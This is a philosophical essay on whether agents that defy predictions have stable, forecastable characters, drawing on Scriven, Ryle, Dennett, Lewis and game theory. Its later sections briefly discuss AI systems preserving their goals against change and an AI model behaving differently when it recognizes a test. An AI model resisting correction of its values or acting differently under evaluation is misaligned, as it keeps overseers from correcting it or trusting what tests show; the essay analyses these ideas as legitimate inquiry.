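*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a way to steer an agent using only accurate predictions. A hypothetical predictor controls the agent by choosing which predictions to share. Because its predictions must be accurate, it can announce only acts that the agent would perform after hearing the announcement, which are the fixed points of the response function. An agent that does the opposite of whatever it hears has no fixed points, so the predictor cannot control it this way.

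That protection lasts only as long as the predictor insists on being right. A predictor willing to make false announcements can bring about any act that some announcement would lead the agent to perform. A counterpredictive agent always has at least two such acts. If every announcement led to the same act, announcing that act would be correct, and the response function would have a fixed point, which a counterpredictive agent's function lacks. So anyone who knows a counterpredictive agent's response function has some choice about what the agent does. The only boxes in the table of response functions that nobody can steer are "always red" and "always green", and both are perfectly predictable.

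*Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) is about a branch of game theory in which what people want can depend on what others believe. It describes a taxi passenger who is the opposite of the diner. She feels guilty if she lets a driver down, so she tips exactly what she thinks he expects. In the example she can only guess what that is, but a driver who could convince her of his expectations would in effect set his own tip, up to the amount in her wallet. His forecast would then come true, whereas the waiter can steer the diner only by giving a forecast that turns out false.

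He also needs her to believe that he means it. The diner wants to surprise the waiter, so she cares about what he expects, which may differ from what he says. If she realizes that he says "fish" to sell stew, she knows that he expects stew and can surprise him by ordering fish. Otherwise she orders the stew, eats a dish worth 7 instead of one worth 10, and fails to surprise him. Ismael's box responds only to the input, so it can't detect this trick, and a colleague could use it to control the box's output repeatedly.

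In discussing a well-known puzzle, Scriven warns about the gap between what a predictor announces and what the predictor believes. Someone tells you that they will give you a party tomorrow and that you won't be able to predict it. You might reason that the announcement lets you predict the party, so an unpredictable party can't take place. Convinced of this, you are surprised when the party happens. The announcement was true, but you couldn't safely work out from it what to expect.

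Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent can choose its own pattern of responses to its advantage. A diner who resolved to ignore all forecasts would always get her fish, but she would give up the pleasure of proving waiters wrong, which she values more than getting fish instead of stew.

### When each side reasons about the other

Once the diner considers why the waiter says what he does, and the waiter considers how she will interpret it, we can no longer look up her order in the table. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to drawing a map of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road to make it wrong. They find the same problem in rock-paper-scissors if both players are trying to win and can predict each other better than chance.

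Game theory's usual answer is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. The strategies may involve chance, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each player plays each move with a one-in-three chance.

Suppose the waiter writes his forecast on a slip that the diner can't see, and that he gains only from being right, by the same amount whichever dish it is. No equilibrium has the diner ordering a definite dish. If she were certain to order fish, he would write "fish" and she would do better with stew. If she were certain to order stew, he would write "stew" and she would do better with fish. In the only equilibrium:

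- The diner orders fish half the time and stew half the time.
- The waiter writes "fish" five times in seven and "stew" twice in seven.

Fish surprises the waiter 2/7 of the time, so it is worth 10 + 2 = 12 to the diner. Stew surprises him 5/7 of the time, so it is worth 7 + 5 = 12. Salad always surprises him but is worth only 4 + 7 = 11. She therefore has no reason to prefer fish to stew or to order salad. The waiter is right half the time whether he writes "fish" or "stew", so he can't do better either.

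The diner likes fish more than stew, yet she orders them equally often because otherwise the waiter would always bet on whichever she ordered more. Her preference shows up in his forecasts instead. If the fish improved and became worth 11 to her, he would write "fish" 11 times in 14, up from 10 in 14, and she would still order it half the time. He has to bet on fish more often to stop her from ordering it every night.

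Her values therefore determine which dishes she orders, but how often she orders each depends on what the waiter wants. If being right about stew were worth twice as much to him as being right about fish, she would order fish two-thirds of the time and stew one-third. Forecasting these frequencies would require studying the waiter as well as the diner. A forecast of "fish or stew" would always be right if it were kept from her, but if she heard it, she might order salad to defy it.

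Which dishes she orders also depends on how much she values surprise (s). If s is below 3, she always orders fish. Between 3 and 9, she divides her orders between fish and stew. Above 9, she also orders salad, and chooses each of the three dishes a third of the time. So the more contrary she is, the less we can say about what she will eat.

Adding a dish makes the diner harder to predict only if she likes it enough. With s at 7, a pie worth more than 5 to her would join the fish and stew, and the waiter's success rate would fall from a half to a third. Scriven therefore advises a contrary agent to add options, even somewhat worse ones. In his Cold War example, an attacker might strike either of two cities, and a defender who concentrates its missiles on the right one has a 75% chance of stopping the attack. The defender succeeds 37.5% of the time, but only 15% of the time if the attacker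 might strike any of five cities. The advice doesn't apply to options like the diner's salad, which is too poor to be worth choosing.

Motives other than a taste for surprise can force an agent to randomize. Battigalli and Dufwenberg give an example with two players who reward kindness and punish unkindness. The first player can end the game, which leaves the second with 5, or let her decide. She can then take 9 and leave him with 1, or give him 9 and keep 1. If he expected her to take the 9, letting her decide was generous, and she wants to repay him by giving. If he expected her to give, he was trying to profit at her expense, and she wants to punish him by taking. When this motive is strong enough, she wouldn't want to carry out any definite plan that he correctly anticipated, so she defies his expectations even though she doesn't value surprise.

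Real people or machines may not reach such an equilibrium. Demski and Garrabrant object that the agents are simply told what their world is like, which leaves open how they could learn it. If each tries to learn it by simulating the other, they get stuck in an infinite loop, much like Lewis and Richardson's predictor and avoider.

Scriven's own account was more cautious than the equilibrium analysis. He held that a predictor can have no reliable grounds for expecting the agent to depart from a purely random choice, but that the agent may still just take the option it likes best. He called the situation "absolutely indeterminate". In practice, he expected the agent to settle eventually on a mixture that leans slightly towards its preferred options. The size of the lean would depend on how sensitive the predictor is, as with bluffing in poker.

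That lean is compatible with the diner's even split. The equilibrium assumes a waiter who would immediately exploit any tendency to order fish, and against a slower waiter she can order fish more often without being exploited. Scriven's caution seems right for a single dinner between strangers, where the equilibrium is a poor guide to what she will order. The equilibrium becomes a better guide over many dinners, because the waiter has time to notice her habits.

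### Forecasting the odds

If the diner does settle into ordering fish half the time, the waiter might try announcing that frequency. Scriven's rule for defying statistical forecasts, which answers a forecast of r% with a frequency of (100 − r)%, would leave her at 50%. But she need not follow that rule, and could respond to the announcement by ordering fish 80% of the time.

This would make her individual orders easier to forecast. A waiter who noticed the change could write "fish" on a hidden slip every night and be right 80% of the time. With two dishes worth ordering, any departure from an even split helps someone who always bets on the dish she orders more often. Over many dinners, she can falsify the public statement about her habits or keep each order as unpredictable as possible, but not both.

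The waiter could also announce new odds each night. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) compares how well calibrated such forecasts can be when the other party sees them before acting and when it doesn't. A forecaster is calibrated if, over the long run, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. An agent that sees the forecast first can make the event happen exactly when the stated chance is below 50%, so the forecast is always off by at least 50 percentage points. When neither side knows the other's decision before making its own, the forecaster can guarantee calibration, a result the paper credits to Foster and Vohra (1998).

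The forecaster again needs secrecy, and effectively loses it by following a fixed rule that the agent knows. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being able to predict a particular choice. A waiter who privately puts the chance of fish at 50% every night is perfectly calibrated for a diner who orders it half the time, but he has no idea what she will have tonight.

All this assumes that she can split them randomly, and people are bad at that. Aaronson once wrote a program that invited users to press the G and H keys in any order they liked and tried to predict each press. It only checked which key had usually followed the same short sequence before, yet it was regularly right about 70% of the time. The users weren't necessarily trying to beat it, so a determined contrarian might do better. But if the diner is no more random than they were, a waiter with a record of her past orders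 could beat even odds without knowing that she is contrary.

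## The argument from regular defiance to stable values

So far the diner's contrariness has been an assumption. A waiter who has only watched her order one unpredicted dish after another would have to infer it. The inference is a natural one, since someone who keeps proving people wrong probably likes doing so and will probably carry on. No philosopher seems to have published this argument in full. Scriven states a one-sentence version as an objection to his own theorem. Much of what a fuller version needs comes from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), a book about what we mean when we describe people's minds, and from Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), an essay on predicting people from what they believe and want. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

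1. An agent that defeats forecasts far more often than chance would must be sensitive to them.
2. If this sensitivity survives changes in the wording of the forecast, its subject and the person making it, the best explanation is that the agent has a standing aim.
3. We can forecast a standing aim from past conduct.
4. So regular defiance is evidence of a predictable character.

Premise 1 holds for carefully chosen forecasts. Premise 2 proves less than it seems to, because a standing aim can lead an agent to defy forecasts without caring about defiance itself.

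### Telling defiance from chance

An agent that ignores all forecasts and chooses between two acts by tossing a fair coin will still defy ten forecasts in a row with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. If it chooses at random among n acts, the probability of k straight defiances is ((n − 1)/n)^k, which falls much more slowly as k grows when n is large.

| Number of acts | Chance that a random chooser defies ten forecasts running | Straight defiances needed to bring chance below 1 in 1,000 |
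|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 66 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 688 |

Slips weaken the evidence further. With two acts, a random chooser defies at least nine forecasts out of ten about once in 93 attempts.

These figures give the probability of the record if the customer orders at random, but the waiter wants the probability that the customer is contrary, given the record. Suppose one customer in a hundred defies every forecast and the rest order at random. If there are two dishes, ten defied forecasts in a row raise the probability that a customer is contrary from 1% to about 91%. If there are ten dishes, the same record raises it to only about 3%.

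Random choice isn't the only alternative to contrariness, though. A customer who always orders stew will prove wrong every waiter who always says "fish", even if she ignores what they say. Scriven describes a predicting instrument with a constant "pointer error", which might always point to the dish one line above the customer's actual order. All its forecasts would fail without anyone defying them. A trial period would reveal the error, and the instrument would then be as useful as an accurate one. We could also test the customer by reading the corrected forecasts aloud, since they will come true if she is indifferent to them and fail if she is contrary.

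A simpler method is to choose the forecasts at random, as Scriven does in his head-turning experiment. If each of n forecasts is equally likely and the agent ignores them, the chance that a forecast matches the act is 1/n, whatever the agent's habits. With a two-dish menu, a customer who always orders stew will match half of the random forecasts on average, and so will a customer who tosses a coin. So with random forecasts, the figures in the table apply to every agent that ignores forecasts.

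Random forecasts are still a slow test when the menu is long. A waiter who knows that a customer usually orders fish can test her faster by comparing her orders when he tells her his forecast with her orders when he keeps it to himself. Suppose he forecasts fish every night for twenty nights and draws lots to pick the ten nights on which he tells her. He is right on nine of the ten silent nights and on none of the nights he tells her. If telling her made no difference, the chance that all nine correct forecasts would fall on silent nights is 11 in 184,756, or about 1 in 17,000. The test works with a menu of any length because he is forecasting what she would otherwise have ordered.

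A result like this would convince most people that she responds to what the waiter says, but it wouldn't show that she is contrary. She may suspect that waiters recommend whatever the kitchen needs to get rid of, and so take "you'll have the fish" as a reason to avoid it.

### One aim or many rules

We should be able to detect that kind of suspicion by changing the subject and the forecaster. If she also defies her sister's forecast of which film she will see, stale fish can't be the reason. But we have to rule out agents like Ismael's box, which defies forecasts because of a rule and has no aims. The box and a determined contrarian would both defy ten announced forecasts with certainty, so we can't tell them apart from ten defiances. We need trials in which the rule and the aim would lead to different acts.

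Rewording the forecast is one such trial. The box responds only to a prediction in a particular form, so someone who says "I bet it's green this time" gets no reaction. Ryle's account of dispositions explains why this difference matters. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would break if something struck it, even if nothing ever does. Ryle calls brittleness a single-track disposition because it nearly always shows itself in the same way. Most character traits show themselves in varied ways. Jane Austen had to show the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* acting, speaking, thinking and feeling in many situations to convey her particular kind of pride, because no standard reaction would have captured it.

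The box's contrariness is like brittleness, while a person's is more like pride. Her contrariness might lead her to order stew one evening and, years later, to learn the violin because her brother said she would never stick at anything.

Ryle also describes how we tell whether someone has a disposition of the richer kind. A soldier hits the bull's eye, and we want to know whether it was luck or skill. If he is skilled, he can do it again, or come close, when the wind strengthens, the range changes or the target moves. He can probably also advise the soldier next to him. No single sign settles the matter, but Ryle thinks a modest number of varied performances usually does. Premise 2 applies the same test to defiance.

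What an agent says can also be evidence of whether she is defying a prediction. In another of Ryle's examples, a drunk chess player makes the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. The spectators attribute it to luck because most of his moves break the rules or have no point, and because he couldn't explain what the move achieved. Similarly, if the diner can't say what the waiter forecast, she probably wasn't defying it. But we should check her account against her conduct. Ryle imagines a skater who insists that the ice will hold but keeps to the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle. Likewise, a diner who insists that she doesn't care what anyone expects, but never orders until she has heard the waiter's guess, probably does care.

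Dennett gives a reason for thinking that variety is evidence of an aim in particular. We constantly predict what other people will do by treating them as rational agents, working out what they ought to believe and want given their situation, and expecting them to act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behavior we can reliably predict in this way, over a wide range, really does have beliefs and desires. To keep everything from qualifying, he excludes cases where the strategy gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move, but we could already predict that. Saying that the box wants to prove us wrong seems to fail for the same reason, since we can predict every flash just as well from the rule on the lid.

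Dennett also points out that a thermostat's mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it to different equipment. So even if we say that the thermostat believes the room is too cold, nothing in the mechanism makes its state a belief about rooms. This applies even more clearly to Ismael's box, whose circuit turns each of two inputs into the opposite output. If we connected the circuit to a light sensor and a lamp, it would make a good night-light. Nothing in the circuit makes its input a forecast rather than a measurement of daylight. Ismael acknowledges that the box's workings look paradoxical only when we interpret the input as a prediction.

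Suppose we give the thermostat a way to see shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. Dennett argues that each addition leaves fewer other jobs the mechanism could do, until in practice only one interpretation of its states makes sense. The same should be true of contrariness. A machine that could recognize a forecast in a sentence, a raised eyebrow or an insurer's refusal, and find a way to falsify each, would be poorly suited to other jobs, such as serving as a night-light. It would be hard to describe what all its responses had in common without mentioning forecasts and the aim of defeating them.

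Someone could object that a long list of separate rules would produce the same behavior. We can partly test this. With 20 wordings, 10 subjects and 5 forecasters, there are 1,000 combinations, each with two possible acts. If an agent has a defiant rule for half of the combinations and chooses at random in the rest, it will defy the forecast in a randomly picked combination with probability 0.75, and will defy 20 in a row only 0.3% of the time. An agent with rules for nine-tenths of the combinations will do so 36% of the time. Twenty trials can therefore rule out a list that covers half the combinations or fewer, but not one that covers nearly all of them.

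The difference between an aim and a nearly complete list hardly matters to someone forecasting within those 1,000 combinations. *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett's essay on Ryle's book, compares this sort of disposition to a bank balance. The balance sums up a huge number of conditional facts about which payments the bank will honor, what it will charge and how much cash its machines will dispense. How the bank keeps track of these facts is a question for its technicians.

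The difference matters when the agent meets a situation that the list doesn't cover, and Ryle's account isn't much help to the argument there. He compares explaining an act by someone's character to saying that the glass broke when the stone hit it because it was brittle, an explanation that names no hidden cause. But if "contrary" only summarizes how the diner reacts to forecasts, it can't also be our reason for expecting the same reaction to a new kind of forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* reports that philosophers have long rejected the behaviorism they associated with him, and that the parts worth keeping survive in functionalism, which defines mental states by the roles they play. Premise 2 fits functionalism better, because it treats the aim as something in the agent that helps produce its defiance and would still operate in a new situation.

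### Defiance as a means and as an end

Even if the agent has an aim, that aim may not be to defy forecasts. A poker player may raise whenever she learns that her opponent expects her to fold. If she does this however he reveals his expectation, on any kind of hand and against any opponent, she passes all the tests in premise 2, but her aim is to win money. A shopkeeper who takes a different route to the bank whenever he hears that someone has guessed his usual one may only want to avoid thieves. Scriven says that in cards, business, love and war, proving someone wrong is often worth more than choosing an option on its merits. He separately mentions "pure" contrapredictive motivation, which seems closer to the diner's motivation.

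These agents differ most clearly in what would make them stop.

| Change | The box | The poker player | The diner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone puts the forecast in unfamiliar words | Stops | Carries on | Carries on |
| The forecaster no longer gains anything by being right | Carries on | Stops | Carries on |
| Someone offers the agent a large reward for doing as forecast | Carries on | Stops | Stops |

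The box has nothing to weigh the reward against, so it keeps defying forecasts whatever the consequences. This makes it the most persistent of the three and the easiest to stop by accident.

The middle row separates defiance as a means from defiance as an end, and we can put numbers on it. Suppose a player hides a coin in one hand and pays her opponent $1 if he finds it. He unwisely says "left" while she can still move the coin. If she cares only about money, defying him is worth $1 to her, so she'll hide the coin in her left hand if somebody pays her more than that. If proving him wrong is also worth $5 to her, it takes more than $6. In general:

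price of compliance = money at stake + value of surprise

We can't tell from a single price how much of it comes from the stake and how much from an interest in surprise. A player who wants more than $6 to comply might have $6 at stake and no interest in surprise, while another might have $1 at stake and value surprise at $5. If we change the stake by the same amount for both, their prices change by that amount. But when nothing is at stake, the first player will comply for a penny and the second still wants more than $5.

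So premise 2 omits the most informative factor to vary, what the forecaster stands to gain. The premise may still be true, since the poker player does have a standing aim. But someone who inferred from her record that she loves proving people wrong would expect her to defy her husband's forecast of her breakfast, and she probably wouldn't.

It may be hard to arrange a case with nothing at stake. The poker player has some reason to stay unreadable even in a friendly game, because an opponent could learn something useful for a serious one next month. Someone who believed that any predictability would eventually help an enemy might defy forecasts nearly everywhere without enjoying it. Dennett allows that two rival accounts of a person's beliefs and desires may be about equally good and better than any others, and that could be the situation here for a long time. But the two accounts still imply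 different behavior if she were certain that nobody could ever use what they learned, so if she came to feel safe, her behavior would eventually show which account was right.

### Forecasting the aim

A record of defiance supports a forecast about the next choice much better than a forecast about a long run of choices. Suppose we initially consider every rate of defiance between 0% and 100% equally likely, and the diner then defies all of the first ten forecasts. A standard result, which also goes back to Laplace, gives a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that she will defy the next one. The probability that she will defy all of the next ten is only 11/21, or 52%.

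This calculation assumes that her underlying rate of defiance doesn't change, and premise 3 depends on a similar assumption. More trials on the same afternoon would improve our estimate of how contrary she was that afternoon. To find out whether her aim is lasting, we would have to spread the trials over months and test her when she is tired, cheerful, in company and in a hurry.

If the diner does have a standing aim, some forecasts about her are surprisingly robust. Dennett imagines that a Mrs. Gardner answers the telephone and tells her husband to pick up a bottle of wine, because he is about to bring his boss home to dinner. A listener can predict that within the hour a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian who knew all of physics, but never thought about beliefs and desires, could make the same prediction only by calculating a huge number of events, including a collision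 that the car narrowly avoids. The listener can ignore these details because the husband will adjust to most of them. A contrary aim works similarly. If the stew has run out, the diner will find some other way to avoid the fish, so a friend can forecast "not the fish" without seeing the menu.

Dennett admits that forecasts like this are often coarse. The strategy can't predict a stock trader's exact purchases or a politician's exact words, but it may predict that the trader won't buy utilities today or that the politician will side with the unions against his own party. It can also narrow a chess player's many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen sensible ones.

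Scriven's view that we can explain a contrary agent's decision only afterwards seems to conflict with premise 3. He even suggests that rational contrapredictive behavior is probably always "emergent", so that at each stage we have to explain it by a higher law than any we discovered before. If this were true of the agent's character, we would have nothing constant to forecast.

But Scriven's claim is about which option the agent will choose. His theorem allows the predictor to know that the agent is contrary, and he points out that information that includes this fact can't imply any specific choice. The theorem therefore doesn't count against premise 3, but it doesn't support it much either, because it requires only that the agent has the contrary motive when it chooses. A motive that lasted one evening would be enough.

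However, his distinction between explaining and predicting does reveal a danger. If the diner orders stew after hearing "fish", we can say that she is contrary. If she orders the fish, we can say that she was too hungry tonight to care about surprising anyone. An observer who lets how much she values surprise vary from night to night can explain any series of orders, much as we fitted the lectern's desires to its immobility. To avoid this, the observer should commit to a forecast of her character before the trials, such as that she will defy at least 18 of the next 20 announcements. If there are two dishes and the announcements are random, a customer who wasn't listening would do this in about one in 5,000 sets of 20 trials.

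A forecast of this kind also avoids a problem Scriven finds in forecasts of acts. He notes that a mysterious predicting device might be right throughout a trial period and then fail because its success would make its readings part of the information the agent shares with the predictor. A record of defiance doesn't undermine itself this way unless the agent also objects to forecasts of its character.

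### Disowning a character

The existentialist objection to premise 3 is that a person's past never settles what she will be next. The diner may have defied waiters for twenty years, but tonight she has to choose again, and she can decide that she isn't that sort of person any more. Scriven rejected what he called the existentialists' nihilism, but he thought they were right that we can't do without genuine choice even if determinism is correct.

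This is probably right about the diner's own point of view. She can't decide what to order by looking up her record and predicting that she'll be contrary. Her friend doesn't have to make the decision, however, and can use the record. The friend also needs to know how often people disown their characters, which doesn't follow from the fact that they always can. If the diner has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of giving up defiance for good, the probability that she will still be contrary is 99.9% tomorrow and 69% a year from now. The existentialist objection is a reason to trust forecasts about the distant future less. It would defeat premise 3 only if people disowned their characters often, or did so because somebody had forecast their behavior.

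The narrator of Dostoevsky's 1864 novella *Notes from Underground* imagines that science has found a formula for human desires and listed all our future actions in tables. He says people would then do something perverse just to prove that they are not piano keys. If somebody replied that the tables could include the perversity too, he says, a man would deliberately go mad to be rid of reason and win the argument.

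This is weaker evidence against premise 3 than it sounds. The narrator says he values independent choice, even when it harms him. He complains that people who list human advantages always leave this one out, and that it won't fit any classification. But Scriven does include it, as the value of surprise, and the narrator ranks that value above everything else on the list. He also says what he would do if someone produced the tables, and what he would do if the tables covered his reaction. A reader who believed him could therefore make a disposition-level forecast about him.

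The Underground Man may not mean his threat to go mad. He admits to joking, and he has spent forty years underground talking about defiance, so Ryle would want to see what he does. If he did go mad, our forecast would be right up to that moment, but we would have little idea what he would do afterward.

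## Whether an agent can defy a forecast of its own character

Suppose that instead of predicting the diner's next order, the waiter tells her, "You always order something other than what I predict." If she cares only about proving predictions of her orders wrong, his statement can remain true after she hears it. But if she is a higher-order contrarian, who also dislikes other people describing her character, she can prove him wrong by ordering the fish the next time he predicts it.

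She can refute "always" with one order, but a forecast that allows exceptions takes more orders to refute. Suppose the waiter announces that she will defy at least 90 of his next 100 forecasts, and then says "fish" every night. To prove him wrong, she has to order the fish at least 11 times. Each time, she gives up a stew worth 7 and a surprise worth 7 for a fish worth 10, a loss of 4. She will do this only if refuting his description is worth more than 44 to her, so the strength of her contrariness about her own character can be measured too.

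### Announcing an act and a reaction

In a more elaborate version of Ismael's box, the forecaster would enter a predicted color and a forecast of whether the machine will comply with that prediction or defy it. The machine would then do whatever makes the second forecast false.

| Announced color | Announced reaction | The machine flashes | Color forecast | Reaction forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
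| Red | Comply | Green | False | False |
| Red | Defy | Red | True | False |
| Green | Comply | Red | False | False |
| Green | Defy | Green | True | False |

No forecast of the machine's reaction can be both announced and correct. But the machine, like the original box, follows a fixed rule, and a bystander can use that rule to predict every flash as long as they don't enter the rule into the machine.

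Whenever the forecaster announces that the machine will defy his color forecast, that forecast comes true. The machine can't avoid this, because "it will flash red" and "it will flash something other than red" can't both be false. Adding more colors wouldn't help. Scriven's rule that an agent with n options can prove n − 1 forecasters wrong applies when each forecaster names a single act. So a forecaster who cares only about the color can announce it correctly if he also makes a false claim about the machine's character.

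### Adding more levels

The forecaster could next try describing how the machine responds to claims about its reactions. Suppose the machine always falsifies the last claim it receives.

1. The forecaster enters "red", and the machine flashes green.
2. He enters "red" and adds "you will defy that". The machine flashes red.
3. He adds a further claim, "you will falsify what I just said about defying". The machine flashes green.

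Each claim he adds correctly describes what the machine would have done without it, but adding the claim makes it false. The flash changes color each time, however many claims he adds. Lewis and Richardson's predictor has the same problem, because the agent violates the final forecast however often the predictor changes it.

A bystander can cover all these levels with one claim, "The machine falsifies the last claim it receives," which remains correct as long as the machine doesn't receive it. To predict the next flash, the bystander only has to work out which color would make the last claim the machine received false.

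This casts some doubt on Scriven's suggestion that we have to explain contrary behavior by ever higher laws. He adds that each higher law can be exact and can itself be explained. But his agent has all of the predictor's information, so it can act against any law the predictor discovers. The hierarchy of laws could arise from this sharing of information even if the agent's character never changed. At least for an agent as regular as the machine, a predictor who doesn't share what they know needs only one law.

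People probably lose interest in refuting forecasts after a level or two. Suppose the diner wants to refute claims about her character but doesn't care about claims that she wants to do so. The waiter can tell her, "You'll have the fish. No, you'll have something else, because you're contrary. Actually, you'll have the fish to prove me wrong about that." She orders the fish, and his last claim is true. A forecaster can safely disclose a description one level above the highest level the agent cares about, which is why the rule painted on the lid of Ismael's box stays true.

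### "You will falsify this very forecast"

A forecaster might try to cover every level at once by announcing, "You will falsify this very forecast." If the agent falsifies the forecast, what it predicted has happened, so it is true. If the agent makes the forecast true, the agent has falsified it, so it is false. The liar sentence, "This sentence is false", produces the same contradiction. The machine can still flash red or green, but neither flash counts as complying or defying, because the forecast doesn't rule out either color.

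The forecast "You will falsify this very forecast" poses a different problem from the equation P = not-P. In the case the equation describes, the forecast on the slip of paper and the act are separate, so they can differ, and the forecast is then false. The self-referential forecast would need its own truth value to differ from itself, which is impossible.

"You will make this very forecast true" has the opposite problem, because we can consistently call it either true or false whatever the agent does. Similarly, if we ask Ismael's oracle whether it is about to answer "yes", either answer is correct.

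The waiter's complaint "You falsify everything I tell you" is paradoxical only if the diner has falsified all his other forecasts. It then behaves like the liar sentence, "This sentence is false." If even one of those forecasts has come true, the complaint is just false. The diner's friend can avoid the problem by saying "She falsifies forecasts of her orders," which doesn't apply to itself because it isn't a forecast of an order. The logician Alfred Tarski dealt with the liar sentence in a similar way, by allowing a sentence to call another sentence true or false only if the other is at a lower level.

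The paradox therefore comes from a badly formed forecast, and doesn't show that the agent lacks a stable character. Scriven defends his own result by comparing it with Gödel's theorem, but the comparison fits the regress better. Gödel's formula resembles the liar sentence, but it concerns what a system can prove, so it can be true without contradiction. Just as each strengthened system has a new unprovable formula, the forecaster always leaves some true description of the machine undisclosed, and disclosing it creates the need for another.

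### Changing an act and changing a value

The machine's rule never changes, however many claims it receives, but a person might falsify a forecast of her character by changing her character. Suppose the waiter tells the diner, "You'll still enjoy proving waiters wrong a year from now." She would have to stop enjoying that by then to refute him, and ordering the fish tonight wouldn't be enough.

There is a general argument that an agent won't change its goals to defy a forecast. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that advanced AI systems will usually protect their utility functions, the scores by which they rank outcomes. A book-loving agent, for example, has a strong reason to prevent anyone from giving it the goal of burning books, because it would then work against everything it had wanted. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, similarly argues that any agent whose goals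 extend into the future is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later.

Suppose a pill would permanently remove the diner's pleasure in surprising people, and the waiter will say "fish" at each of her next 250 dinners. If she changes her order from stew to fish tonight, she loses 4. If she takes the pill, she will order the fish every time, and by her present values she will lose 4 at each dinner, or 1,000 in all. She therefore loses much more by changing her values than by changing one act. But if refuting the waiter's forecast is worth more than 1,000 to her, taking the pill is better by her present values.

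Bostrom limits his argument to final goals, meaning things an agent wants for their own sake, because agents routinely change their subgoals when they learn something new. The poker player who defies forecasts only to win money could stop defying them without losing anything she cared about. So a forecaster has to establish that the agent values defiance for its own sake before relying on this argument.

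*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objects that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to pursue its goals rationally, because it no longer has the abandoned goal. This may be right about what rationality requires, but the diner decides whether to take the pill while she still enjoys surprising people. She has a reason to refuse it if she cares now about future surprises, but not if she cares only about tonight's dinner and can take the pill after dessert. The asymmetry between acts and values therefore depends on how much the agent cares about the future. A forecaster needs only the weaker claim that agents usually keep their values, whether or not rationality requires it.

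A more practical difficulty is that an agent can act against a value without losing it. If the diner orders the fish every night for a month, the waiter may conclude that she is no longer contrary. But she may still be contrary and be giving up 4 a night to mislead him. She has little reason to give up 1,000 to really change if she can mislead him for 120, which makes pretence more likely. Similarly, an AI model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would elsewhere.

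Some agents may nevertheless want to change. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose final goal is to become the type of agent that is motivated by compassion. He also notes that an agent might change its goals to satisfy or frustrate other people's preferences about what its goals should be. Agents may also accept a change to avoid something worse. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a defeated military system that would rather be modified in a way that preserved some of its goals than be completely destroyed.

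A higher-order contrarian could have an even more direct reason to change its character. If the diner most values refuting forecasts of her character, then the forecast that she will remain contrary gives her a reason to stop being contrary. Omohundro describes a similar utility function, which counts how long the utility function stored inside the system has the value zero. The system does best by replacing its own utility function with zero. He considers this obscure and probably not something we would want to build. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, lists self-referential contradictions as one of four possible sources of weakness in Omohundro and Bostrom's theory.

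These exceptions weaken the claim that agents keep their values, but they don't make the agents unpredictable. Anyone who read Omohundro's strange utility function would expect the system to erase it. A friend who knew how badly the diner wanted to refute the waiter could predict that she would take the pill.

The diner can also use this method only once. After taking the pill, she no longer enjoys proving people wrong, so if the waiter predicts that she will never enjoy it again, she has no reason to refute him. She could keep changing only if she still had some wish to refute descriptions of herself, and that wish would be a lasting trait that her friend could forecast.

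Her friend can predict what she will be like afterwards only because the pill has a known effect. If she threatened to go mad instead, like Dostoevsky's narrator, her friend might predict that her values would change without knowing what the new ones would be.

### Dispositions that vanish when tested

The diner who stops being contrary as soon as someone calls her contrary resembles a case that philosophers have discussed for other reasons. Ryle's account of brittleness suggests that a thing has a disposition if it would give the right response to the right stimulus. In *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), C. B. Martin challenged this with a wire connected to a machine he called an electro-fink. In one version, the wire is live while nothing touches it, but no current would flow if a conductor did, because the machine would immediately make the wire dead.

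David Lewis, who had written the reply to Scriven with Richardson three decades earlier, calls a disposition "finkish" if it would disappear as soon as someone tested it (*Finkish Dispositions*, 1997). In his example, a sorcerer is fond of a fragile glass and resolves to cast a spell making it unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. Until then he does nothing to it. Lewis argues that the glass is still fragile, because it is exactly like the other fragile glasses from the same production line.

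A disposition is masked when it remains but something prevents the response. For example, someone who swallows a poison with its antidote may survive, though the poison is as poisonous as ever. Some people would say that the antidote masks the poison's disposition to kill, and others that the poison is disposed to kill only when taken without its antidote. Lewis suspects that they may not really disagree.

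A diner who orders the fish to refute "You always defy me" is still contrary, but her disposition is masked. She still enjoys surprising the waiter about her order, but tonight she would rather surprise him about her character. The elaborate box keeps its disposition too, since it still flashes green if the forecaster enters "red" and says nothing about its reaction. If the diner took the pill, her contrariness would instead be finkish, because the waiter's forecast would lead her to lose the trait it described.

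If we describe her disposition more broadly, as a tendency to falsify whatever people say about her, nothing masks it, and she exercises it when she orders the fish. A friend who knows this broader description would therefore predict tonight's order correctly, while one who knows only that she defies forecasts of her orders would not.

Lewis's discussion of timing gives a reason to expect masks more often than finks in people. A finkish disposition has to disappear quickly enough to stop the response. His example is a circuit breaker, which can prevent electrocution by cutting the current after it starts flowing but before it kills anyone. The diner may have only two minutes to order after hearing the waiter's forecast. That is enough time to choose a different dish, but probably not to lose a lifelong pleasure without a pill. Her compliance tonight is therefore much better evidence of a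 mask than of a fink. If she were still complying a year later, a real change would be more plausible.

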